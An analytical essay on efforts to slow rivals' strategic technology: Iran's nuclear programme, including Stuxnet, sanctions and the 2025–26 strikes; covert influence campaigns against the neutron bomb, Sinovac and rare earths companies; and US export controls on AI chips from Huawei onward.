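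The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel and the United States began their bombing campaign that day. Israel struck first, and American bombers joined nine days later. Iranian officials then accused the agency of supplying the pretext for the bombing. In September 2026 Iran rejected routine inspections as "irrational" under continuing aggression, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). Inspectors can only check accusations if the accused state lets them in, and a state has less reason to do so if it expects to be bombed after they report their findings.

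### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged, or was at least meant to damage, centrifuges at Natanz. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged responsibility for it, but the journalist David Sanger reported in 2012, based on interviews with officials, that the two countries had built it together. Advocates of sabotaging a rival's AI projects now cite Stuxnet as a precedent.

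The plant was unreliable to begin with. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the German security specialist Ralph Langner (2013), describes its centrifuges as an obsolete European design that Iran acquired through Pakistani traffickers and never managed to run properly. Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke and by using a protection system that shut off failing ones while the rest kept spinning. Operators were used to seeing a few stopped centrifuges on their screens.

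Langner distinguishes two versions of the attack. The earlier one, which existed by 2007, took over the protection system and closed valves, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded a short period of normal sensor readings, then replayed them to the control room in a loop while the real pressure rose.

The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead, first making them spin too fast and later slowing them almost to a stop. It suspended the ordinary control program, which then stopped updating the speeds in memory, so any screen displaying them would have kept showing the last normal values without a replay. Many accounts say this version used the replay trick too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

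Langner infers that the attackers behind Stuxnet wanted centrifuge rotors to wear out early with no obvious cause. Neither version of the malware seems to have been meant to wreck the plant all at once. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed together, Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly quickly.

The 2009 version could spread by itself between ordinary Windows computers, which made it easier to notice. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010 and alerted the rest of the industry. Researchers worked out from the code what equipment it targeted. The code also contained a dormant form of the older attack, which later helped them recognise a sample that someone had submitted to a virus-scanning service in 2007 and nobody had understood at the time.

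The extent of the damage from Stuxnet is less certain. Inspectors reported a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that this exceeded even these machines' normal breakage. Iranian statements fit the timing. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, who had headed Iran's atomic agency, as saying in late 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago". President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. In November 2010 Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, noted another unexplained stoppage. But inspectors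 could count the missing machines without knowing why they had failed, and Langner accepts that something else could have been the cause.

Officials in the Obama administration put the delay to the programme at 18 months to two years, according to Sanger, but production figures suggest a much shorter one. Albright's institute, quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), called the effect "significant". But the institute's update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, also concluded that the attack had not even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Albright and Walrond (2011) calculated in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that by 2011 Iran was making about 150 kg of it a month with 5,860 centrifuges. At that rate, 1,000 centrifuges produce about 26 kg a month. Losing them for a year would have reduced output by roughly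 300 kg, or two months of production, and probably less, because many of the installed machines were not yet enriching uranium.

This calculation leaves out any delay in expanding the plant and any lasting harm to the surviving machines. Albright and Walrond found that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges for its output in 2011 than in 2010, which could be a sign of such harm, but the machines' old design would explain it about as well.

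Two scholars who examined the evidence in 2013 thought Stuxnet had delayed Iran's enrichment only slightly. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyber weapons are hard to build and only slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. The Cato Institute quotes his estimate that Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", and adds that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

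*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the Stuxnet attack may have helped Iran on balance. Barzashka argues that the Iranians learned from it to protect their plants and could "progress quietly" while the world believed they had suffered a major setback (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*). Barzashka concedes that the programme might have grown faster without the attack. This is the argument's weak point, because growth after an attack doesn't show that the attack had no effect.

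The operation seems to have deprived Iran of a few months of production and delayed the expansion by an unknown amount. Sanger reported that American officials also hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If it helped do that, counting centrifuges may greatly understate its value.

Nobody has a comparable measure for the killings. Iran blamed Israel, which generally neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. The best-known victim, Fakhrizadeh, had led the old weapons effort. Enrichment expanded after both waves of killings, so the programme can't have depended on any of these people by then. Fear may still have kept some recruits away.

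### Did sanctions bring Iran to the 2015 agreement?

The first UN sanctions mainly covered nuclear and missile goods and the people and firms that dealt in them, but the measures of 2012 hit the whole economy. Under American law, foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil risked penalties, with exemptions for countries that kept cutting their purchases. The EU, which had bought roughly a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped buying altogether, and SWIFT disconnected the main Iranian banks.

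| Time | Crude oil exports, million barrels a day | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 2.5 | Up to 20 per cent; about 8,000 centrifuges installed |
| 2013 | About 1.1 | Up to 20 per cent; about 19,000 centrifuges installed |
| Early 2018 | About 2.5 | Up to 3.67 per cent; about 5,000 centrifuges in use; stock below the agreed limit of 300 kg |
| 2020 | Under 0.5 | Up to 4.5 per cent; stock about 2,400 kg |
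| Mid-2025 | About 1.5 | Up to 60 per cent; stock about 9,900 kg, including about 440 kg at 60 per cent |

The enrichment figures come from IAEA reports. The later oil figures are less reliable because Iran hid many of its shipments and analysts had to estimate them by tracking tankers.

The timing supports the view that sanctions led Iran to accept the agreement. Oil paid for much of the state budget, and the Iranian currency lost more than half its market value in 2012. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted, and in November Iran accepted an interim freeze. Under the final agreement, it put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. Iran is very unlikely to have done this with its oil income intact.

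The United States also made concessions. Since 2006 the Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, but American negotiators dropped this demand in secret talks in Oman, which began before Rouhani's election, and the agreement let Iran keep about 5,000 centrifuges running. In 2005, when Iran had very few centrifuges, it had offered to accept limits and inspections, but the Europeans refused because they wanted no enrichment at all. The sanctions probably made Iran accept tighter limits than it wanted, while its growing number of centrifuges led the United States to allow more enrichment.

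Before 2013, Iran would most likely have kept expanding its enrichment programme even without outside pressure. It had designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges before the UN imposed any sanctions, so the growth in enrichment as sanctions tightened is weak evidence that pressure drove Iran to enrich more.

The evidence for that reading is much better after 2018. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran stayed within the agreement's main limits for about a year after the American withdrawal. In May 2019, days after the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, Iran announced that it would start to exceed those limits. Later steps followed particular attacks. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing in November 2020, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent. Two days after the blackout at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich to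 60 per cent, a level it had never reached. Iranian leaders may have wanted these steps already and used the attacks as an opportunity, but they had not taken them while the agreement was working.

The sanctions of 2018 cut oil exports more deeply than those of 2012 but produced no agreement. One difference was what Iran could gain by giving in. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set 12 conditions, which went far beyond the nuclear programme and included pulling Iranian forces out of Syria. Iran had also met the nuclear conditions once before, and the next American president had cancelled the deal. Fearon's commitment problem also applies to the state that imposes sanctions, which has to convince the target that relief will last. Chinese refineries bought increasing amounts of Iranian oil at a discount, so exports had partly recovered by 2025.

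### From sabotage to air strikes

By then, the most urgent problem was the uranium Iran had already enriched. A worm that breaks centrifuges can slow the growth of a stockpile but can't reduce it. The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, and uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kg of it could yield one bomb if Iran enriched it further, so the stock of mid-2025 was enough for about ten.

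Iran had also built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain, where it was harder to reach. Sabotage could still do harm, and the 2021 blackout may have done more than Stuxnet. According to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Albright suspected that the loss of both main and backup power had destroyed centrifuges, because they need to slow down gradually. But Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, so the attack made the stockpile problem worse.

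Iran removed many of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, and inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making. A government that knows less about a programme it fears is likely to give more weight to the worst case.

Finally, open war had become less risky for Israel. Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, that is, when a state doesn't dare to attack openly. For years Israel had to expect a barrage of rockets from Hezbollah if it bombed Iran. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, and that December Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria. In the worked example with the prize of 100, this would mean that the expected losses from war may have fallen so far that a hybrid measure was no longer the better choice.

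This is an inference from the order of events. Israeli leaders gave a different reason, that Iran was about to get a bomb, although American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that it was not building one.

Unlike Stuxnet, the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, this time openly. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA has not been able to check. Two months after the strikes, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and the sanctions came back into force in late September.

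On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of Trump's main stated reasons for the attack, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which it had never done in response to Stuxnet or the sanctions.

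The two sides signed an interim deal on 17 June. American officials quoted in the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) said that Iran would have to dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely at once. The deal left the rest of the nuclear dispute to two months of further talks. On 22 June Vice-President J.D. Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails 'good foundation' for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

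Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November. By then the IAEA's board had again reported Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Murphy writes that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to Reuters, the agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported in early November that Trump was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. Before the bombing, the IAEA could estimate Iran's highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms, but negotiators now have to bargain over a stockpile whose location and condition perhaps only Iran knows.

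## Covert campaigns to discredit a rival's technology, from the neutron bomb to rare earths

The sponsors of influence operations usually hide, unlike Iran's accusers, who mostly spoke in their own names and made some claims that inspectors could check. The Soviet Union ran a covert campaign against the American neutron bomb in 1977, the US military ran one against a Chinese vaccine in 2020, and a pro-China network ran one against three rare earths companies in 2022. Each campaign built on a worry that people already had, which probably made its messages more convincing but also makes it very hard to tell whether they changed anything.

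### The neutron bomb, 1977–78

The "neutron bomb" was a small nuclear warhead, mainly for short-range missiles. It produced more radiation and less blast than other warheads, so it could kill tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. NATO planners liked it because the Soviet bloc had many more tanks. Critics feared that a less destructive warhead would be more tempting to use. The public learned of it on 6 June 1977, when the journalist Walter Pincus reported in the Washington Post that a budget bill included money for it. According to an aide quoted in *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015), a history that draws on American, Dutch and German archives, the story surprised even President Carter's defence secretary and national security adviser.

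Soviet media attacked the neutron bomb from late June and started a mass campaign a month later. A CIA study of September 1977, included in *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978), tracked the campaign's growth. American monitors were recording more than 3,000 items of Soviet commentary a week. Hardly any were about the bomb in early July, but it was the leading subject from 25 July to 14 August. The World Peace Council, a communist-run body that presented itself as an independent peace group, organised a "Week of Action" in August. Its allies took protests to American consulates in Istanbul and several West German cities, and Pravda printed a joint appeal by 28 communist parties.

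The Soviet campaign's main message was that the neutron bomb killed people but spared property, which supposedly showed what capitalists cared about. Rothenberg (1982), in *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union*, found two further arguments throughout the Soviet press: the weapon would make nuclear war easier to start, and Germany would be the battlefield. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made similar points in letters to Western governments in January 1978. Much of the campaign was therefore open, but Moscow hid its influence over groups that seemed independent. Soviet officials called open and covert methods together "active measures" (CIA, *The World Peace Council and Soviet Active Measures*).

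The campaign was most successful in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party had lost five of its seven seats in the lower house in May 1977 and needed a popular cause. That August it launched "Stop the Neutron Bomb", which collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. The Dutch security service, which apparently had informants in the party, later reported that the campaign's leaders had coordinated closely with Soviet and East German officials. It also found that the party had sought non-communist partners while keeping control.

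Nobody knows what the whole campaign cost. The CIA estimated in the early 1980s that the United States would have to spend over $100 million to duplicate it, and people have often repeated this figure as the amount Moscow spent. Van Dijk thinks the figure looks high, and a former Soviet diplomat interviewed for InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* also doubted it. One historian put East German spending at about half a million guilders, or roughly $250,000, of which the Dutch party received a fifth. That excludes the Soviet Union's own spending.

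### Did the campaign stop the bomb?

Carter didn't want to build a weapon for Europe that no European country would accept on its soil. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, didn't want his country to be the only host. Belgium and the Netherlands were the other suitable hosts, but the Dutch government had only 77 of 150 seats in the lower house, and up to ten members on its own side did not feel bound to support it. The Dutch defence minister resigned over the weapon in March 1978. The allies still seemed close to a compromise by the middle of that month, but then Carter had second thoughts and wanted to cancel the weapon. His advisers persuaded him to defer production instead, which he announced on 7 April.

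Rothenberg concluded from Soviet commentary after the decision that Moscow believed its own pressure was the main reason for it. Moscow may have been partly right. If 1.2 million signatures made it harder for a weak Dutch government to accept the warhead, they also made it harder for Schmidt, and so for Carter.

Much of the opposition, however, arose independently of the Soviet campaign, as the timing shows. A Dutch social democrat questioned the government about the neutron bomb on 28 June 1977, when Soviet commentary was only beginning. On 21 July, days before the Soviet campaign took off, the West German Social Democrat Egon Bahr called the weapon "a symbol of the perversion of thought". Carter also had doubts by then. His national security adviser later wrote that Carter "did not wish the world to think of him as an ogre".

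The protest movement also had causes of its own. Wittner (2003), in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78*, traces its revival to the end of the Vietnam War, which freed activists to work on other issues, fear of nuclear power, and worsening relations between the superpowers. The CIA study itself attributed some newspapers' attacks on the bomb to "honest dislike". Van Dijk considers Dutch reluctance important to the outcome but calls the wider public aversion "more decisive". Nehring and Ziemann (2012), writing about the peace movement of the 1980s, object that historians of Soviet propaganda tend to guess at its impact instead of studying the activists.

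The Soviet campaign most likely made an unpopular weapon more unpopular, especially in the Netherlands. But Carter backed out just as the allies were coming to accept the weapon, so his decision probably owed more to his own doubts than to any new outside pressure. Nobody can say whether he would have had the same doubts if there had been less opposition in Europe.

The success was also temporary. Ronald Reagan ordered production of the warheads in 1981, although they stayed in the United States. The Soviet Union, encouraged by Carter's decision, next campaigned against new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe. These protests were much larger, but NATO still began to deploy the missiles in 1983.

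### The US military and the Sinovac vaccine, 2020–21

China supplied the Philippines with masks, test kits and later vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the US military worried that this would increase Chinese influence there. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the military responded by using fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack the quality of the Chinese supplies, including Sinovac's vaccine, the first available to Filipinos.

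Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that matched descriptions from former US military officials. That count covers only one platform and doesn't measure how many people saw the posts. The campaign also covered other countries in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Middle East, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024). For Muslim audiences, the military amplified the claim that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac denied using pork products, according to the Chinese outlet Newsgd's summary of the Reuters findings.

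The evidence of sponsorship is unusually strong because the sponsor admitted it, though not publicly. After the Reuters investigation, the Philippine health department asked for an inquiry, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024), and a Senate committee opened hearings. Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reported that Harry Roque, a former presidential spokesman, revealed the Pentagon's reply, dated 25 June 2024, in a podcast. The Express Tribune quotes the reply as calling the campaign "misaligned with our priorities". The Pentagon added that it had greatly improved its oversight of such operations since 2022.

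Health experts told Reuters that the campaign had put innocent lives at risk. There is no reliable estimate of how many people refused a vaccine because of it. Many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines because of a dengue vaccine that more than 800,000 Filipino children had received before its maker disclosed in 2017 that it could make the disease worse in some people. Sinovac's vaccine prevented only about half of symptomatic cases in a Brazilian trial, which gave people another reason to hesitate. The Philippines also had too few doses in early 2021, so low vaccination rates don't show how many people were unwilling.

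The campaign could still have done serious harm. When Sinovac was almost the only vaccine available, people who rejected it often had no alternative, so a campaign against one Chinese product could have the same effect as a campaign against vaccination in general. It also gave China a real grievance. *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that the campaign damaged the United States as well, which seems likely in an allied country.

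### DRAGONBRIDGE and the rare earths companies, 2022

Rare earths are 17 metals used in electric motors, electronics and weapons. China produced about 60 per cent of the world's supply in 2021 and provided 78 per cent of American imports between 2017 and 2020, according to *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022), an article for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The Australian company Lynas was the only large refiner outside China, with a refinery in Malaysia and another planned in Texas.

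Mandiant, an American cybersecurity firm, uses the name DRAGONBRIDGE for a network of thousands of fake accounts that has promoted China's political interests since at least 2019. In 2022 some of these accounts targeted Lynas. They posed as Texans or as worried Western women, warned of radiation and toxic waste, called for protests and told investors not to buy its shares. That June the network also targeted two companies with plans for North American production, Appia Rare Earths & Uranium of Canada and USA Rare Earth.

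Some posts combined real events with false images. Zhang found a photograph of a real Malaysian protest from 2019 posted next to pictures of sick people, including a child near an unrelated mine in Guatemala. Another account invited people to a protest that activists had scheduled for a date three years earlier.

Zhang attributes the network to the Chinese Communist Party because the accounts reused profile pictures from suspended accounts, had earlier spread the same attacks on a Chinese virologist, and posted in similar patterns. This is good evidence that the accounts belonged to a known network, but weaker evidence of who was paying for it. Murphy (2022) reports in *Pro-China agents posed as activists to protest US, Canada mines* that Mandiant thought it unclear who was behind the campaign. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Washington Times (2022) that China was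 among the biggest victims of disinformation.

The attacks closely followed company news. Posts about Lynas became more frequent after it announced a $120 million Pentagon contract for the Texas plant in June 2022. The accounts also became more aggressive after Appia and USA Rare Earth presented new plans, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022). Other posts criticised President Biden's March 2022 decision to use emergency powers to expand American mining of critical minerals.

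The most likely reason for this pattern is that new plants threaten China's position more than existing ones. China can use rare earths as leverage only while buyers have no other supplier. After China blocked rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan backed a $250 million deal with Lynas and cut its reliance on Chinese supplies from 90 to 58 per cent within a decade. A project is also easiest to stop before construction, when it still needs permits, investors and the agreement of people living nearby.

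The operators evidently found tweets by searching for keywords, which may explain some of the timing. Zhang found that the accounts replied within days to every tweet with the hashtag #Lynas, and sometimes attacked people who had mentioned the environmental writer Mark Lynas. Any announcement that got people talking about the company would therefore have produced more replies. But keyword searches don't explain the choice of companies, or the images that the operators designed specifically for American audiences.

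The campaign reached few people. It started no real protests, so some accounts posted unrelated photographs and pretended that it had. Zhang's best example of a popular post had 126 likes, some of which may have been fake. One apparently real investment account did express shock at the allegations. The researchers quoted in CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* saw more careful targeting than before, but thought that "poor execution" limited the campaign's effect. Clues such as accounts created at the same time, with random characters in their names, made the network easy to spot.

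Exposure did not stop the campaign. In August 2022 the head of Lynas, Amanda Lacaze, was still seeing bot posts every day, according to Mining Weekly's *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’*. In 2024 Google was still removing the network's accounts in large numbers and finding little engagement with them (Butler, in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*). Because the network costs little to run, it can presumably continue despite repeated failures.

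### Why borrowed worries hide the effect

It is easier for an influence operation to find people who are already afraid and tell them they are right than to create a new fear. This makes the operation's effect hard to measure, because those people might have acted the same way without it.

| Campaign | Worry that already existed | What the sponsor wanted | What else pushed the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
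| Soviet Union against the neutron bomb | Nuclear war in Europe | NATO gives up the warhead | Carter's doubts; allies' fear of being the only host |
| US military against Sinovac | Unsafe vaccines | Less Chinese influence | Weak trial results; the Philippines' territorial dispute with China |
| DRAGONBRIDGE against rare earths companies | Radioactive and toxic waste | New plants stall | Local opposition; problems with permits and finance |

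Comparing people who saw the messages with people who did not is little help, because the operators choose their audience. In 2022 some of the fake Texans posted in a public Facebook group called "STOP LYNAS!", which had about 1,200 members, according to Vumetric's *Pro-China Group Uses Dragonbridge Campaign to Target Rare Earth Mining Companies* (2022). If the group's members later opposed the plant, that would not show that the posts had persuaded them. Comparing opinion before and after a campaign has a similar weakness, because operators like to join an argument that is already growing and may well keep growing without them.

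The effect may also be too small to detect but still matter. Suppose 49 per cent of a town opposes a refinery and a covert campaign raises this to 51 per cent. That change would decide a local vote, but a poll of 1,000 people could easily miss it because the margin of error is about three percentage points. The Dutch government of 1978 was similarly vulnerable to small shifts, since it had only two seats more than half the house. Experiments can measure how such messages affect people chosen at random, but they don't show what swayed a particular decision.

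Most of the people who describe these campaigns have a reason to exaggerate them. Soviet officials wanted credit for Carter's deferral, and the Soviet ambassador to the Netherlands received an award for helping to awaken Dutch opposition. The CIA sent its neutron bomb study to a congressional subcommittee examining the agency's relations with the media, and an internal note recommended sending it because it "helps our cause to demonstrate the media capability of the Soviets". Cybersecurity firms sell protection against the threats they report. Their findings can still be correct, and Mandiant openly reported that DRAGONBRIDGE had achieved little.

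### Honest critics and foreign agents

Real people opposed Lynas long before the fake accounts appeared. Gawen (2019), in *The victory against Lynas and environmental solidarity*, describes more than a decade of grassroots protest in Malaysia, where a retired schoolteacher chaired the group Save Malaysia, Stop Lynas. In December 2018 a Malaysian minister told the company that it needed a safe plan for its radioactive waste. Several reviews, including one by the IAEA, have found that the refinery complies with the rules, so the critics may be wrong about the danger, though their dispute with the company was genuine.

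After Mandiant published its findings, Lynas claimed that they showed "direct and mutual engagement" between the fake accounts and Malaysian activists, according to News Hub Asia's *Mandiant reports disinformation campaign, Dragonbridge targets rare earths supply chain*. Malaysiakini reported that Wong Tack, a Malaysian member of parliament, demanded evidence and names. The demand was reasonable, because the published examples show fake accounts copying the activists' photographs and answering strangers' posts, which anyone can do without the other side's consent. The engagement would be mutual only if activists had answered, and even an answer would not show that they knew who was writing to them.

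American politicians had used similar reasoning against the peace movement. In a 1982 speech preserved by the Reagan Library, the chairman of the Senate's subcommittee on security and terrorism said he had held up a resolution supported by Peace Links, an antinuclear group, because two organisations represented on the group's advisory council had links to Soviet fronts. This objection relied on indirect associations and had no bearing on whether the resolution was a good idea.

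The Dutch case suggests a better test, which is to look for money, instructions or shared control of accounts. These can show foreign direction, while agreement with a foreign government's view cannot. The Dutch security service had information about meetings and coordination between the organisers of "Stop the Neutron Bomb" and communist governments. That was evidence only about the organisers, and most of the 1.2 million people who signed presumably just disliked the weapon. The same distinction matters in the American argument over data centres, where many residents have their own reasons to object.

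Falsely accusing critics of being agents also helps the sponsor of a covert campaign. If officials or companies dismiss honest critics this way, those critics have good reason to trust them less, and the next real exposure will be easier to dismiss. The dispute over Lynas, meanwhile, continues in public. In July 2026 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs call for cancellation of Lynas' rare earth supply contract* (2026) carried activist groups' demand that Lynas give up its contract with the United States, this time over alleged complicity in human rights violations in Palestine. China would benefit if the groups succeeded, but that alone is no reason to think it is behind them.

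## American chip controls, from Huawei to the overseas data centre rule of 2026

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI mostly through published rules, whereas the campaigns against Lynas and Sinovac were covert. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules, and companies search them for gaps. BIS developed its main legal tools against one company, Huawei, before using them against Chinese AI as a whole.

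### Huawei as the trial

In 2019 Huawei was the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment and the second-largest maker of smartphones. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries or cut off their networks, which Huawei denied. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, which bars foreign organisations from receiving controlled American goods without a licence. Its stated reason was that Huawei had allegedly broken American sanctions on Iran. A week later President Trump suggested that Huawei could become part of a trade deal with China, which made it harder to convince allies that the issue was security.

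The listing hurt Huawei's phone sales outside China, because Google could no longer supply its apps for new models. It had much less effect on Huawei's chip supply. Huawei designed its own phone processors, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured them. American law generally covered a foreign product sold to Huawei only if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and TSMC's chips fell below that threshold.

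BIS got around this limit with the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In May 2020 BIS adapted the rule so that foreign plants using American chipmaking tools needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Practically every advanced chip plant uses such tools. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other firms, so BIS extended the licence requirement to those in August. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in September.

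Reagan had claimed similar authority over foreign factories during the gas pipeline dispute of 1982, and European governments told their companies to disobey. TSMC, however, complied. It couldn't run its plants without American tools, its biggest customer was Apple, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

Washington was also pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of the 5G mobile networks they were building. Australia had already done so in 2018 on its own assessment. Threats worked poorly on other allies. The American ambassador in Berlin warned in March 2019 that intelligence sharing could suffer. Germany waited until 2024 to agree with its phone companies on removing Huawei from the core of their networks, and gave them until the end of 2026 to do it. Even Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network.

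Britain reversed that decision in July 2020. Its cyber security agency had concluded that the new American rule would force Huawei to rebuild its equipment with unfamiliar chips, and that the agency could no longer vouch for the result. Many members of the governing party wanted Huawei out anyway, but the chip rule gave the government a technical reason it had lacked six months earlier.

Huawei's revenue fell 29 per cent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. This was partly because Huawei had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

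Huawei's recovery was partly due to Chinese chips. In August 2023 it released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC didn't have the most advanced Dutch chip-printing machines, so it used older ones and exposed the finest layers several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The phone caused some alarm in Washington, but its processor was less advanced than the one TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. Huawei also still sold most of its phones in China after the recovery. The controls failed to break Huawei, but they set its chips back by several years.

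### The AI chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS applied the same tools to a whole country. Selling Chinese buyers the most powerful AI chips, or the machines that make advanced chips, now required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS also barred Americans from helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS did not offer to lift the controls if China changed a policy.

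To decide which chips are too powerful, BIS uses a measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. BIS multiplies by bit length because most AI chips can do roughly twice as many operations if each number is half as long, so a limit on operations alone would depend on which length the seller chose to advertise.

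The first version of the rule covered chips with a score of at least 4,800 only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, left the calculating speed unchanged, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. Slow links can delay training, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results, but good engineers can reduce how often chips wait for each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its V3 model of December 2024, which it trained on 2,048 H800s.

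In October 2023, a year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the condition about links between chips. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not assemble the same power from many small chips. The rule covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries as well. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* described the purpose as closing loopholes and mentioned press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

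Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It scores about 2,370, just below a threshold of 2,400. It is poor for training models, but its large amount of fast memory helps it run finished ones.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
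| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | Free until April 2025; under licence from July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule again and put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to an AI processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of this memory, so it was a better chokepoint than the processors.

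### Selling the older chips, 2025–26

For most of the following year the government loosened the controls, though not steadily. The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the reasons BIS gave, including the burden on industry and the resentment of countries placed in the second tier.

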